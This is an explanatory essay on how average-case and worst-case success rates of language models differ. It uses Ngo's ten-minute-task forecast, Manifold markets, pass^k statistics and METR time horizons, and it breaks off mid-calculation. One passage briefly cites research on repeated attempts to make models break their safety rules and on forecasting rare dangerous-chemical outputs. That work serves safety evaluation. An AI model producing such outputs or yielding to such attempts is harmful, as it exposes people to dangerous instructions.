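# Worst-case and average-case performance of language models on short professional tasks, and how the choice between them changes a forecast

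## A forecast about every ten-minute computer task, and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do a good deal of office work that would take a person a few minutes. A model's average-case performance is its success rate across a whole collection of tasks, and its worst-case performance is its success rate on the task it does worst. A model can average above 90% and still fail one of the tasks every time, so a forecast about what AI "will be able to do" can be true if it means average-case performance but false if it means worst-case performance.

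In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, made a forecast strict enough for the difference between worst-case and average-case performance to matter. He predicted that by the end of 2025 neural nets, the type of software that includes language models, would "beat any human on any computer task" that "a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes". This was one of ten forecasts to which he gave more than 50% credence. A commenter took that figure to apply to each forecast separately rather than to all ten together, which is the natural reading. Ngo expected most of the forecasts to take closer to two years, but he allowed 2.75 because other people would judge them by different standards.

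Ngo's forecast covers "any human" and "any computer task", so the machine has to beat the best person at every eligible task. The forecast uses the typical white-collar worker only to define which tasks are eligible. People easily confuse these standards. On Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, a page where users bet play money on the forecast, one trader had to explain the difference to another.

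Read strictly, the forecast was bound to fail. A user of the same page proposed the task of typing your best guess at the US President's current location. Anyone can do this in seconds, but the President will do it better than any neural net. Nobody would count this as a shortcoming of AI, so whoever judged the forecast had to decide which failures to take seriously.

### The basic terms

Every month, a bookkeeper compares two spreadsheets, her firm's ledger and the bank statement, and lists the payments that appear in only one of them. The job takes her about ten minutes. Reconciling two spreadsheets is a *kind of task*, a recurring piece of work, and each month's pair of files is a separate task of that kind. An *attempt* is one run of a model on one task. Models can produce different output from the same request, so each task is worth trying several times. The *success rate* is the share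 of attempts that meet a stated standard. In this example, the list must contain every unmatched payment and nothing else.

Suppose a model attempts the task ten times for each of twelve months (the numbers are invented). It gets eight of the months right every time, and three others nine times out of ten. In December a customer paid one invoice in two instalments, and the model gets the list wrong in all ten attempts. The model succeeds in 107 of 120 attempts, so its *average-case performance* is 89%. The *typical task* is the median month by success rate, where the model succeeds 100% of the time. The *worst-case performance* is 0%, in December.

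A *universal forecast* is a claim that a model will do every task of a stated kind, and a *counterexample* is a task of that kind that the model can't do to the stated standard. December is a counterexample to "the model will reconcile any month's spreadsheets that the bookkeeper can reconcile in ten minutes" if December took her ten minutes. If it took her half an hour, the forecast doesn't cover it, so the model's failure doesn't refute the forecast. In either case, the failure doesn't refute a forecast that the model will average 85%.

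The average and the worst case are also sensitive to different choices. The 89% average gives every month equal weight. If the firm instead weights months by number of payments, a busy December lowers the average, while the worst case stays at 0%. Removing December from the collection raises the worst case from 0% to 90%, but the average only from 89% to 97%. People who disagree about universal forecasts therefore tend to end up arguing about which tasks are eligible.

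### Most tasks, or all of them

Ngo's post is mainly about a weaker claim than the ten-minute forecast. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do roughly what people can do, and Ngo proposed replacing that single threshold with a scale. He called a system a t-AGI if it does better than most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. A 1-minute AGI would have to beat most experts given one minute at tasks such as looking up facts, answering questions about a short text, or blurring an image in Photoshop. For a 1-hour AGI, the tasks include taking exams, writing short articles and doing most tasks in white-collar jobs. In 2023 Ngo rated the existing systems as 1-second AGIs that were close to one minute and a couple of years away from one hour.

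A commenter suggested reading both uses of "most" as 50%. A system could then lose to every expert on 40% of ten-minute tasks and still qualify as a 10-minute AGI, and the December spreadsheet would be irrelevant.

The post comes closest to justifying the step to "any human on any computer task" with Ngo's expectation that the first 100t-AGIs will be far better than any human at tasks that take time t. For ten-minute tasks, that means a system at 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. In the comments, he guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, starting from one second in 2023, which gives about a minute by the end of 2025. He called the guess very haphazard and was open to doubling or halving the interval, but even the faster rate gives only about an hour. The forecast therefore looks a good deal bolder than the framework that motivated it. This doesn't refute the forecast,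 because a system may not need a hundredfold margin to win every time.

Ngo did specify an average for another forecast on his list, which predicted that AI would beat any human at writing down effective multi-step plans for the real world. After this proved controversial, he clarified that he meant any human across many domains, not the best human in each domain. For example, averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, AI would write better business plans than any individual human could. AI must still beat every human on average, but one terrible AI-written plan wouldn't make the forecast false, and neither would a specialist who beats AI only in a single industry. Ngo attached no such clarification to the ten-minute forecast. He might have accepted one if pressed, but as written, the forecast is false if AI loses on a single task.

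This matters more if tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Steven Byrnes, one of the commenters, thought they could. Summarising a 10,000-page book would take a person a month, and he thought AI might do it soon. He thought language models would never do a month of original research on a strange new type of lidar (a laser-based distance sensor). Ngo conceded that AI wouldn't become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps to be smaller than people would think without his framework. If he is right, AI will be able to do all ten-minute tasks fairly soon after it can do most of them. If Byrnes is right, knowing a task's length helps little in predicting when AI will be able to do every task of that length.

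Byrnes also raised the case of the physicist Ed Witten, who could answer many questions about string theory in one second that were far beyond any AI, thanks to intuitions he had built up over years. He suggested that the comparison should only allow the human to start with knowledge that is written down many times on the internet. Ngo replied that one would have to cherry-pick such questions. That is a good answer in defence of a claim about most tasks. It doesn't work for a claim about any task, because a cherry-picked task is exactly what a counterexample is. (Witten's string theory is hardly typical office work, but plenty of office workers also know things that nobody has put on the internet.)

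### Wildeford's market

The forecaster Peter Wildeford turned the forecast into a question that somebody could settle. Manifold users bought YES or NO shares in *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* with a play currency called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the answer is yes, so traders treat a price of 0.25 mana as a 25% chance.

Under his rules, Wildeford would invite people to propose counterexamples in January 2026 and judge them himself, allowing 48 hours of discussion before he resolved the question. He promised not to trade because the outcome depended heavily on his judgement. He expected to consider only publicly available models, and warned that the market might resolve NO even if Ngo was technically right, since a laboratory might have a better model that it had not released.

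To define what a typical white-collar worker can do, Wildeford treated every Manifold user as one by default. He made an exception for users with a very unusual skill, meaning one he wouldn't expect more than 10% of Manifold users to have. This rules out skills like concert piano and string theory but still allows many others, since Manifold users aren't a random sample of office staff. A user named David Bolin offered an example from his own workday. He had spent five to ten minutes adding an automatic save to the column filters of a table in his company's software. He claimed that no current model could have done it, because it needed specific knowledge of the company's code. Wildeford said the task would count.

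The other market on the same forecast, set up by Nathan Young, stood at 41% in September 2024 after very little trading. One participant there suggested tasks that seemed pretty easy to him: scheduling a meeting between three people, submitting an expense report, or making a sign to say that the coffee machine is broken. He doubted that a typical worker could make a pivot table in Excel, or even use Excel to add up a column of numbers. Another trader objected that the forecast is about what a worker *can* do, not what workers usually do. Ngo's forecast looks plausible if only tasks like the coffee-machine sign count, but much harder to meet if Bolin's filters count too.

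Wildeford settled some of the other borderline cases in the comments. Arranging a meeting by email would count, and so would finding datasets on mortality by age in Cambodia. A video call in which you pretend to your boss that you're in the office would not, because he ruled out anything that involves faking a human identity. The thread did not settle whether a task counts if it requires a website that blocks bots, or whether the model must get the same instructions as a person rather than a prompt someone has spent two months perfecting. Allowing such a prompt would remove some counterexamples, but counting tasks on sites that block bots would add many more.

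A user called lexande complained that the market's title sounded as if it would resolve YES if language models beat humans at even one such task. Wildeford changed the title to match Ngo's meaning. On the forum LessWrong, a reader whose first language wasn't English asked whether "any" in Ngo's post meant "all" or something chosen at random. Another reader answered that it usually means each member of the class, which is a much higher bar than a randomly chosen one.

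The question was a good one because "any computer task" can be read in three ways. If it means *some* task, models had probably met the condition before Ngo wrote the sentence. If it means a task picked at random, the forecast is about average-case performance, since the chance of success on a randomly picked task is the average success rate. If it means every task, the forecast is about worst-case performance. Ngo's wording and Wildeford's rules both suggest that it means every task.

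### Why 15% and not 37%

Some time before January 2025, a trader placed an order for 500 mana of NO at a price of 37% and explained why in a comment. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two leading models at the time, had completed about 50% of a set of tasks that take people 4 to 15 minutes. The trader wrote that this was average-case performance, whereas the market was about worst-case performance. The trader therefore thought the crowd was too optimistic and put the chance of YES at about 15%. At a price of 37%, a share of NO costs 0.63 mana. The bet is attractive to someone with the trader's estimate, who would value that share at 0.85 mana.

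Part of this argument is certain, because a model that completes half its attempts across a set of tasks must succeed half the time or less on at least one of them. An average of 50% is therefore evidence against a forecast about every task, but a high average would not have proved the forecast. The models had about a year left to improve, and they might have gone from 50% to 95% on those tasks and still failed the remaining 5%.

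The rest is judgement, because no calculation leads from a 50% average to a 15% chance that every counterexample will be gone by a certain date. The trader also mentioned that the tasks had been "selected for other purposes". Nobody had looked for the models' weak spots, so a deliberate search would presumably have found worse ones. But the set may also have included tasks that require unusual skills, which Wildeford would have excluded.

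A trader on the other side, who had an order in for 1,250 mana of YES at 15%, made roughly that point, arguing that the restriction on skills seemed to exclude much of the long tail of difficult tasks. The two may not have disagreed by much, since a bid at 15% only shows that the bidder thought the chance was higher than 15%.

The exclusion rule helps the forecast. It may help less than the YES trader hoped, but I can't judge that without knowing the bidder's estimate. The rule's wording gives a stronger reason for doubt.

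Wildeford excluded a skill only if he expected no more than 10% of Manifold users to have it. A skill that 20% of them have, perhaps writing database queries, would therefore be included. The YES trader put the cutoff at 90% of users and also included skills that people could learn reasonably quickly, which isn't in the rules.

A more basic problem is that a counterexample has to be a task that people can do and the model can't, and the rule removes only tasks that few people can do. It therefore doesn't exclude the December spreadsheet, which requires no unusual skill, or Bolin's filters, which required none among programmers.

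Another trader, who bought 250 mana of NO, asked whether "any task" meant 90% of tasks, 99%, or that Manifold has to fail to come up with a single counterexample. Wildeford's procedure is closest to the third reading, but it measures the worst case that participants find, which can look better than the true worst case if they don't search hard.

The probability on Manifold fell from 25% on 10 January 2025, when 88 people had traded, to 14% on 17 August, when 95 had. Towards the end, one user wondered whether the market was still open to see how good the models from November really were, and added that it didn't feel close. The market resolved NO on 17 January 2026. Under these rules, one good counterexample is enough for a NO, so the result is compatible with models losing at half of all ten-minute tasks or at one in a thousand.

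Others have made forecasts similar to Ngo's. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, marked this mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, but remarked that jagged capabilities (very strong in some places and weak in others) make such claims difficult to evaluate. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted in 2025 that within a year AI would probably be better, faster and cheaper at any job done from behind a screen. Forecasts of averages, by contrast, can be wrong by a small amount. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overestimated progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with predictions around 90% for the end of 2025.

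### What it takes to be able to do a task

Bolin and Wildeford assumed in their exchange that a model either can or can't do a task. A different pair of markets shows why "can" needs to be defined with a number. Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* reverses Ngo's forecast. It resolves YES if, by the end of 2026, people know of at least one task that most humans can solve and no language model can. It stood at 64% in September 2025. The tasks are pen-and-paper reasoning problems. People get an hour of training from an expert, and models get the best prompt anyone can write, but no internet access and no way to run code. These restrictions make counterexamples easier to find than they would be in an office, where a model can use a calculator.

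Manifold's *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, an earlier version for the end of 2024, stood at 95%, and its commenters disputed the standard for being able to solve a task. The market's creator, Benx, proposed that a model can do a task if some prompt gets it to solve at least three problems out of five. He had the same threshold in mind for people. Another user objected that this isn't what being able to solve a problem means in reality. His company had tried to use a language model to interpret date ranges, and the model was right at most about 80% of the time. The company needed at least 99%, which he was confident an average person would reach with clear instructions.

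The model can interpret date ranges by Benx's standard, but by the company's standard date ranges are a counterexample to the forecast. The result for the bookkeeper's spreadsheets also depends on the standard. If the model must succeed at least three times in five, December is the only month it can't do. If it must succeed at least 99% of the time, the three months it got right nine times out of ten are also in doubt.

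Benx also observed that one can always build the required accuracy into the task. "Solve one easy Sudoku" is a task, but so is "solve ten out of ten easy Sudokus". A lenient standard therefore helps a universal forecast less than it seems to. A model that solves four out of five easy Sudokus comfortably passes the first task but will usually fail the second, and the forecast covers the second too if a person can finish all ten puzzles in the time allowed.

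## How an average success rate relates to the worst case

The bookkeeper's twelve months are few enough to look at one by one, but office work contains thousands of kinds of task, so people usually summarize a model's success rates in one average. You can infer very little about the worst case from that average alone.

Each kind of task i in a collection has a success rate pᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The weights may be equal or may reflect how often each kind comes up at work. The *weighted mean*, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, measures average-case performance. The *minimum* is the smallest success rate. The *share above a bar* is the total weight of the kinds whose success rate is at least some chosen level, such as 90%.

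Two hypothetical models each attempt 1,000 equally weighted kinds of task. The uneven model succeeds 99% of the time on 950 kinds and 10% of the time on the other 50. Its mean is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 94.6%, and its minimum is 10%. The even model has the same mean but succeeds at that rate on every kind, so its minimum is also about 94.6%. If the required success rate is 90%, the even model meets it on every kind and the uneven model meets it on 95% of them. If the requirement is 95%, the uneven model still meets it on 95% of kinds, but the even model doesn't meet it on any.

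The mean success rate limits how much of the total can come from kinds of task with low success rates. If the mean is 94.6%, the model fails about 5.4% of the time overall, so kinds with a success rate below 50% can't make up more than about 11% of the total. The mean is little help in judging a single kind among 1,000. If the kinds are equally weighted, the mean has to exceed 99.9% to rule out a kind that the model never gets right, and 99.99% to guarantee at least 90% on every kind.

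If the 50 weak kinds make up only 0.5% of the work, the uneven model's mean rises to 98.6%, but its minimum is still 10%. Even the minimum can overstate the model's worst-case performance, because the success rate for a kind of task is an average over particular tasks. Nobody could tell from the bookkeeper's 89%, for example, that the model always fails in December.

Means and minimums come apart for real models too. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, had eight models download records from a simulated trade-data service that produced errors and duplicates, then submit a clean set. They varied the faults from run to run and scored each submission from 0 to 1 against the correct records. GPT-4o came fifth by mean score but got 0.00 on its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. (The worst of a limited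 number of runs is a shaky figure, since more runs can only lower it.)

The mean was even less informative in the original version of the test, where the surrounding software retried failed requests and removed duplicates for the model. Two leading models both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script without a language model averaged 96.8.

### Variation between tasks and between attempts

A model with an average success rate of 50% may have an even chance on every task, or it may always succeed at half the tasks and always fail the other half. Running each task several times shows which is true.

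*Pass^k* is the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer service, where a company handles the same request repeatedly and wants it to go right every time. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks. It comes from programming, where a developer can run automatic tests on k versions of a program and keep one that works.

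If a task has success rate p and the attempts are independent, all k succeed with probability p^k and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Writing E for the average over tasks gives

pass^k = E[p^k]

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

For k = 8 and an average of 50%, the two possibilities look like this:

| Success rates behind the 50% average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 0.4% | 99.6% |
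| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% |

Which model is more useful depends on how easily you can check an answer. If checking is easy, the model with an even chance on every task is better, because it will almost always produce something usable within eight attempts. If checking is hard, the other model is better, because you can learn which tasks it does well and use its answers on those without checking them. But its worst-case performance is 0%, so a universal forecast would be false for it under any standard.

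A test that tries each task once can't separate the two. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variation in results into a part due to differences between tasks and a part due to luck on each attempt. For a single attempt at a randomly chosen task, with average success rate μ, the split is

μ(1 − μ) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

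where Var(p) is the variance of the success rates across tasks. At a 50% average the left-hand side is always 0.25. If every task is at 50%, all of this is luck, and if the model always does half the tasks and never the rest, none of it is. Either way, you would see about half the tasks pass. Unfortunately many papers report only pass@1, which is just the average success rate, and too often they base it on a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

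Repeating attempts doesn't make up for having few tasks. With M randomly drawn tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the measured average is Var(p)/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN), where p is the success rate on a given task. Raising N shrinks only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error is 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5.

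In practice nobody knows p, only that the model succeeded in c of n attempts. Yao and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that k attempts all succeed as the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The bookkeeper's model got each of three months right in nine of ten attempts. There are 45 ways to choose eight of those ten attempts, and 9 of them leave out the failed attempt, so the estimate for each of these months is 20%. With the eight perfect months at 100% and December at 0%, pass^8 for the year is about 72%. Pass@8 is 92%, because December is the only month in which eight attempts would all fail.

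Raising 0.9 to the eighth power instead of counting gives 43% for each of the three months. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average. Raising the model's overall average of 89% to the eighth power is worse, giving 40% for the year, far below 72%. It treats the failures as spread evenly over the months, but ten of the thirteen fall in December.

These formulas also assume that attempts are independent. *Bank-World* (2026), a test built around banking work, states that pass^k is the chance that k new attempts all succeed, but only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays fixed. Ten attempts during one website outage are closer to one attempt than to ten independent ones, because the outage affects them all.

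As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks the model always does, and pass@k rises towards the share it can do at all. On a single task with success rate p, each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt has failed by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Across many tasks, pass@k can rise more slowly, because the easy tasks are solved in the first few attempts and those left have very low success rates. If success rates range evenly from 0 to 100%, the share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 11% after eight attempts and 1% after 99.

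*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found slow tails of this sort in data on mathematics problems and on attempts to make models break their safety rules. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Every harmful prompt eventually worked on it, so no resistant prompts remained to slow the curve.

### Searching for a counterexample

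Wildeford's market depended on people proposing tasks that models couldn't do. How likely they are to find one depends on the number of proposals and on how people choose them. Let f be the share of eligible kinds of task that the model can't do. If people propose n kinds at random, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one counterexample is

1 − (1 − f)^n

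If the model fails at 1% of kinds of task, 100 kinds proposed at random have a 63% chance of including one it fails at, and 300 have a 95% chance. If each of the 95 people who traded by August 2025 had proposed one kind at random, they would have had about a 60% chance of finding a failure at that rate, but only a 9% chance if the model fails at 0.1% of kinds. A false forecast that the model succeeds at every kind of task could therefore easily go unrefuted.

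The same formula also gives an upper bound on f, the failing share, after a streak of successes. The chance that a model succeeds at n randomly chosen kinds in a row is (1 − f)^n. For small f, this chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/f, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So after n straight successes, you can be 95% confident that the failing share is below 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. It takes about 300 straight successes to bound the failing share below 1%, and about 3,000 to bound it below 0.1%. No streak brings the bound down to zero, so random sampling can't confirm a forecast about every task, though it can refute one.

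This arithmetic assumes that one attempt is enough to identify a kind of task the model fails. If the model fails only one time in five on some kind of task, a single attempt will usually miss the failure. A single failure may not be enough to count the model as failing that kind either, if the agreed standard is something like Benx's three successes out of five.

People who look for failures deliberately need far fewer tries than they would by choosing at random. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, showed how much a targeted search can help. They took school arithmetic problems and generated around 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They asked models for several answers to each version and counted the majority answer, which filters out occasional slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently.

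The failures were heavily clustered. On a problem about how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came from versions in which the blue fraction was 2/7. On a problem about sweetened coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors came from versions in which the recipe called for one part water. The model often added an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons.

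A tester who notices such a pattern can concentrate on proposals that fit it. If that raises the chance of failure per proposal from 1% to 20%, the tester needs 14 proposals, instead of 300 random ones, for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. Kim and colleagues automated this with a program that tries some versions, identifies which names and numbers go with failures, picks those more often, and repeats.

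It then estimates the failure rate on ordinary versions by giving less weight to failures on versions it picked more often. If a tester checks instalment payments ten times as often as they come up at work, each failure on one should count as a tenth of a failure. Without this correction, the counterexamples can't be used to estimate the average failure rate.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for equal precision. On another problem with another model, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer, and the reduction grew as the majority vote included more answers. These figures cover only combinations of model and problem with enough failures to measure, because Kim and colleagues left out the rest. Office tasks also don't come as templates with a few blanks to vary, but people have other ways to guess where a model will struggle, such as having recently seen it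 fail.

This supports the Manifold trader's doubts about test tasks chosen for other purposes. Failures on one task in 1,000 barely affect an average success rate, and randomly proposed tasks will usually miss them, but a motivated person who knows where to look may find one in an afternoon.

### From a gap in success rates to a gap in dates

A simple model can help forecasters roughly estimate how long the hardest kind of task takes to catch up with the typical one. It uses the *log-odds* of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at a success rate of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. Log-odds can keep rising steadily even as the success rate levels off near 100%.

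Suppose that at time t, kind i has log-odds

m(t) + s × zᵢ

Here m(t) is the log-odds for the typical kind, which rises by r a year. Each zᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) and is negative for hard kinds, while s sets how widely the kinds differ. Among 1,000 draws from that distribution, the lowest is about −3.24 on average. The hardest kind is therefore 3.24 × s behind the typical one, and since both rise by r a year, it reaches any given success rate later by about

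3.24 × s / r years

The success rate you choose as the bar cancels out, so the delay is the same for 50% as for 99%.

Take s = 2. When the typical kind reaches 90%, a kind one standard deviation harder is at 55%, and the hardest of the 1,000 is at about 1.4%. If r is also 2, the typical kind goes from 50% to 88% in a year, and the hardest takes 3.2 years to catch up to where the typical one stood. If r is 1, it takes 6.5 years. The same model gives dates for the other measures:

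| Milestone | Years after the typical kind reaches 90%, r = 2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all kinds reaches 90% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 95% of kinds are at 90% or better | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 99% of kinds are at 90% or better | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Hardest of 1,000 kinds reaches 90% | 3.2 | 6.5 |

The values of s and r are invented, so the table isn't a forecast. It shows how two people with the same views about AI progress could give dates years apart because one means the average and the other means every kind of task. Even the difference the trader asked about, between "any task" meaning 90% of tasks and 99%, changes the date by about a year.

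The delay depends mostly on the ratio of s to r, and the disagreement between Ngo and Byrnes can be read as one about s. The number of kinds matters less. With 100 kinds, 3.24 falls to 2.51, and with 10,000 it rises to 3.85, so splitting office work a hundred times more finely lengthens the delay by only about half.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The normal distribution, for example, excludes kinds of task that are impossible. If the collection includes even one, such as knowing where the President is at this moment, the forecast date for the hardest kind becomes never, while the average success rate drops by a tenth of a percentage point.

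Developers can shorten the delay by training models on the failures that people find, which makes s in the formula shrink over time. If s starts at 2 and falls by 0.25 a year, the delay drops from 3.2 years to 2.3 when r is 2, and from 6.5 to 3.6 when r is 1. These shorter delays are probably too optimistic if developers fix only the failures they hear about, because the known worst case would then improve faster than the true one.

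The formula also assumes that each kind's relative difficulty is fixed, so that all kinds improve together. This may not hold, judging by Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of an open model, Qwen 3.8 27B, before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. On 104 banking-support tasks, the model's average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but its measured success rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those falls will be due to chance, since only 46 tasks, counting both rises and falls, changed by more than chance would explain. Still, a later model can fail at something an earlier one could do, and a universal forecast comes true only when every kind is above the bar at the same time.

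The extra training also did little for tasks the model had almost never completed. Across all five business areas, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts was nearly the same before and after the training. Most of the gain in the average came from the model succeeding more consistently at tasks it could already do sometimes.

### Measuring, extrapolating and checking the tail

One response to all this is to use a measure that lies between the mean and the minimum. The *generalised mean* of success rates p₁ to pₙ with exponent q is

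((p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

The power mean with exponent q is the ordinary mean at q = 1, and it gives more weight to low values as q falls. At q = 0, where the formula needs a limit, it becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n values). At q = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as q goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The even model from the start of this section scores 94.6% for every q. The uneven model scores 94.6% at q = 1, 88% at q = 0 and 69% at q = −1, and its score approaches 10% as q goes to minus infinity.

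*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages the generalised mean over all exponents from −1 to 1. Fourati applied this measure to scores that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's models in ten areas of ability, including mathematics and memory. GPT-5 scored 58% by the ordinary mean and 24% by Fourati's measure, while GPT-4 scored 27% and 7%. Much of GPT-5's drop comes from one area, long-term memory storage, where it scored 0%.

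A score of 0% makes the geometric mean zero however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, one in a million. The result is sensitive to that choice. GPT-5 has one zero across ten areas, so using one in a thousand instead would roughly double its geometric mean, from 16% to about 31%.

Fourati argues for penalizing weak areas because abilities depend on one another, so that a system with no long-term memory can't make full use of its reasoning. That is plausible for broad abilities but less so for office tasks. A model that can't reconcile spreadsheets may still be good at arranging meetings. The argument applies better to a job in which one person has to do both, or to a process that stops if any step fails.

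Zhang and colleagues use a measure from finance that is easier for a manager to understand than a harmonic mean. It is called *conditional value at risk*, and it is the average over the worst few per cent of cases. For the uneven model, the average over the worst 10% of kinds is 54.5%. Neither this measure nor Fourati's can settle a universal forecast, which depends only on the minimum.

It may be possible to extrapolate from a small test to failures too rare to appear in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a model that behaves well on a few hundred requests will misbehave somewhere among many thousands. Its main example is a model giving out instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

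A request that looks safe after one try may still produce a bad answer one time in 1,000. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the probability of a bad answer for each request and track how the largest of these probabilities grows as they include more requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives reasons to expect that if P is the largest probability among n requests, −ln P will fall by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

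Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 requests produces a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Then −ln P, where P is the probability of a bad answer, has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce a bad answer about 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13% of the time.

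When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Their method, which fits a line to the riskiest few requests, underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while fitting a normal distribution to all the requests underestimated it 72% of the time. The delay formula above also infers the hardest case from a normal distribution, so if office tasks behave in the same way, the true delay is longer than the formula gives.

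Given a test on 1,000 spreadsheets, the same method could estimate how often a model fails on the worst of 100,000, but only if the later spreadsheets come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the mix of requests changes. Relying on ten data points also makes the forecast sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test. If nobody in the test paid by instalments, the forecast won't account for failures that instalment payments cause in December.

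Checking each answer avoids the need to predict which tasks will go wrong. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) propose training models to prove that their answers are correct. The model gives an answer and then exchanges messages with a separate program, the verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer. The model can learn from records of exchanges that ended in acceptance, or it can practise with the verifier and learn from its verdicts.

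The guarantee covers the model's average case and the verifier's worst case. The model gives a correct answer and proves it for most inputs from a given distribution, while the verifier rejects wrong answers for every input, whichever model produced them. The model may still fail at some task every time, so proofs don't justify forecasting that it will succeed at every task. But they make otherwise unnoticed errors visible, so a bookkeeper who knows that the December list failed its check can do that list by hand.

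The difficulty is saying exactly what counts as correct. For the spreadsheets, the model could list every pair of matching payments, and a short program could confirm that each pair agrees and that no leftover payment has a match. But a program that checks only for single payments of equal amounts will accept a December list that wrongly reports both instalments as unmatched, so the programmer has to think of instalments beforehand. Nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful.

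## Timed tests: average success on tasks of known length

The bookkeeper's success rates were invented, but METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has measured real ones on tasks of known length. It summarizes each model's results as a *time horizon*, the length of task at which it predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human takes to do the work. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Manifold trader's argument, had a 50% horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, depending on the set of tasks and the software that ran them.

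A time horizon measures average-case performance on tasks of a given length. The underlying data also contain some evidence about worst-case performance, but less than readers might infer from how precise the numbers look.

### From timed tasks to a curve

The current set has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. They belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can mark each attempt as a pass or a failure.

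To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled people to do it as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

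These lengths are rough. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. A task listed at ten minutes could easily be a four-minute or a 25-minute task. Leaving out the people who failed also makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

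METR's ten-minute tasks also differ from Ngo's. METR times people who are new to each project, as a new hire or a freelancer would be, and somebody who already knew the project would be faster. On the other hand, a typical white-collar worker couldn't do most of these tasks in any amount of time. Bolin's column filters would fit well among METR's tasks, but the expense report and the coffee-machine sign wouldn't.

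Each model attempts each task about six to eight times. METR then fits a curve that gives the success rate p on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The fit picks the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight per task to families with many tasks. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, b, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

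p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

### GPT-5 at ten minutes

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR gave it a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdko, in *tdko s shortform*, noted at the time. These two numbers determine the whole curve. At p = 80% the bracket in the formula is 1/4, so

25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/b)

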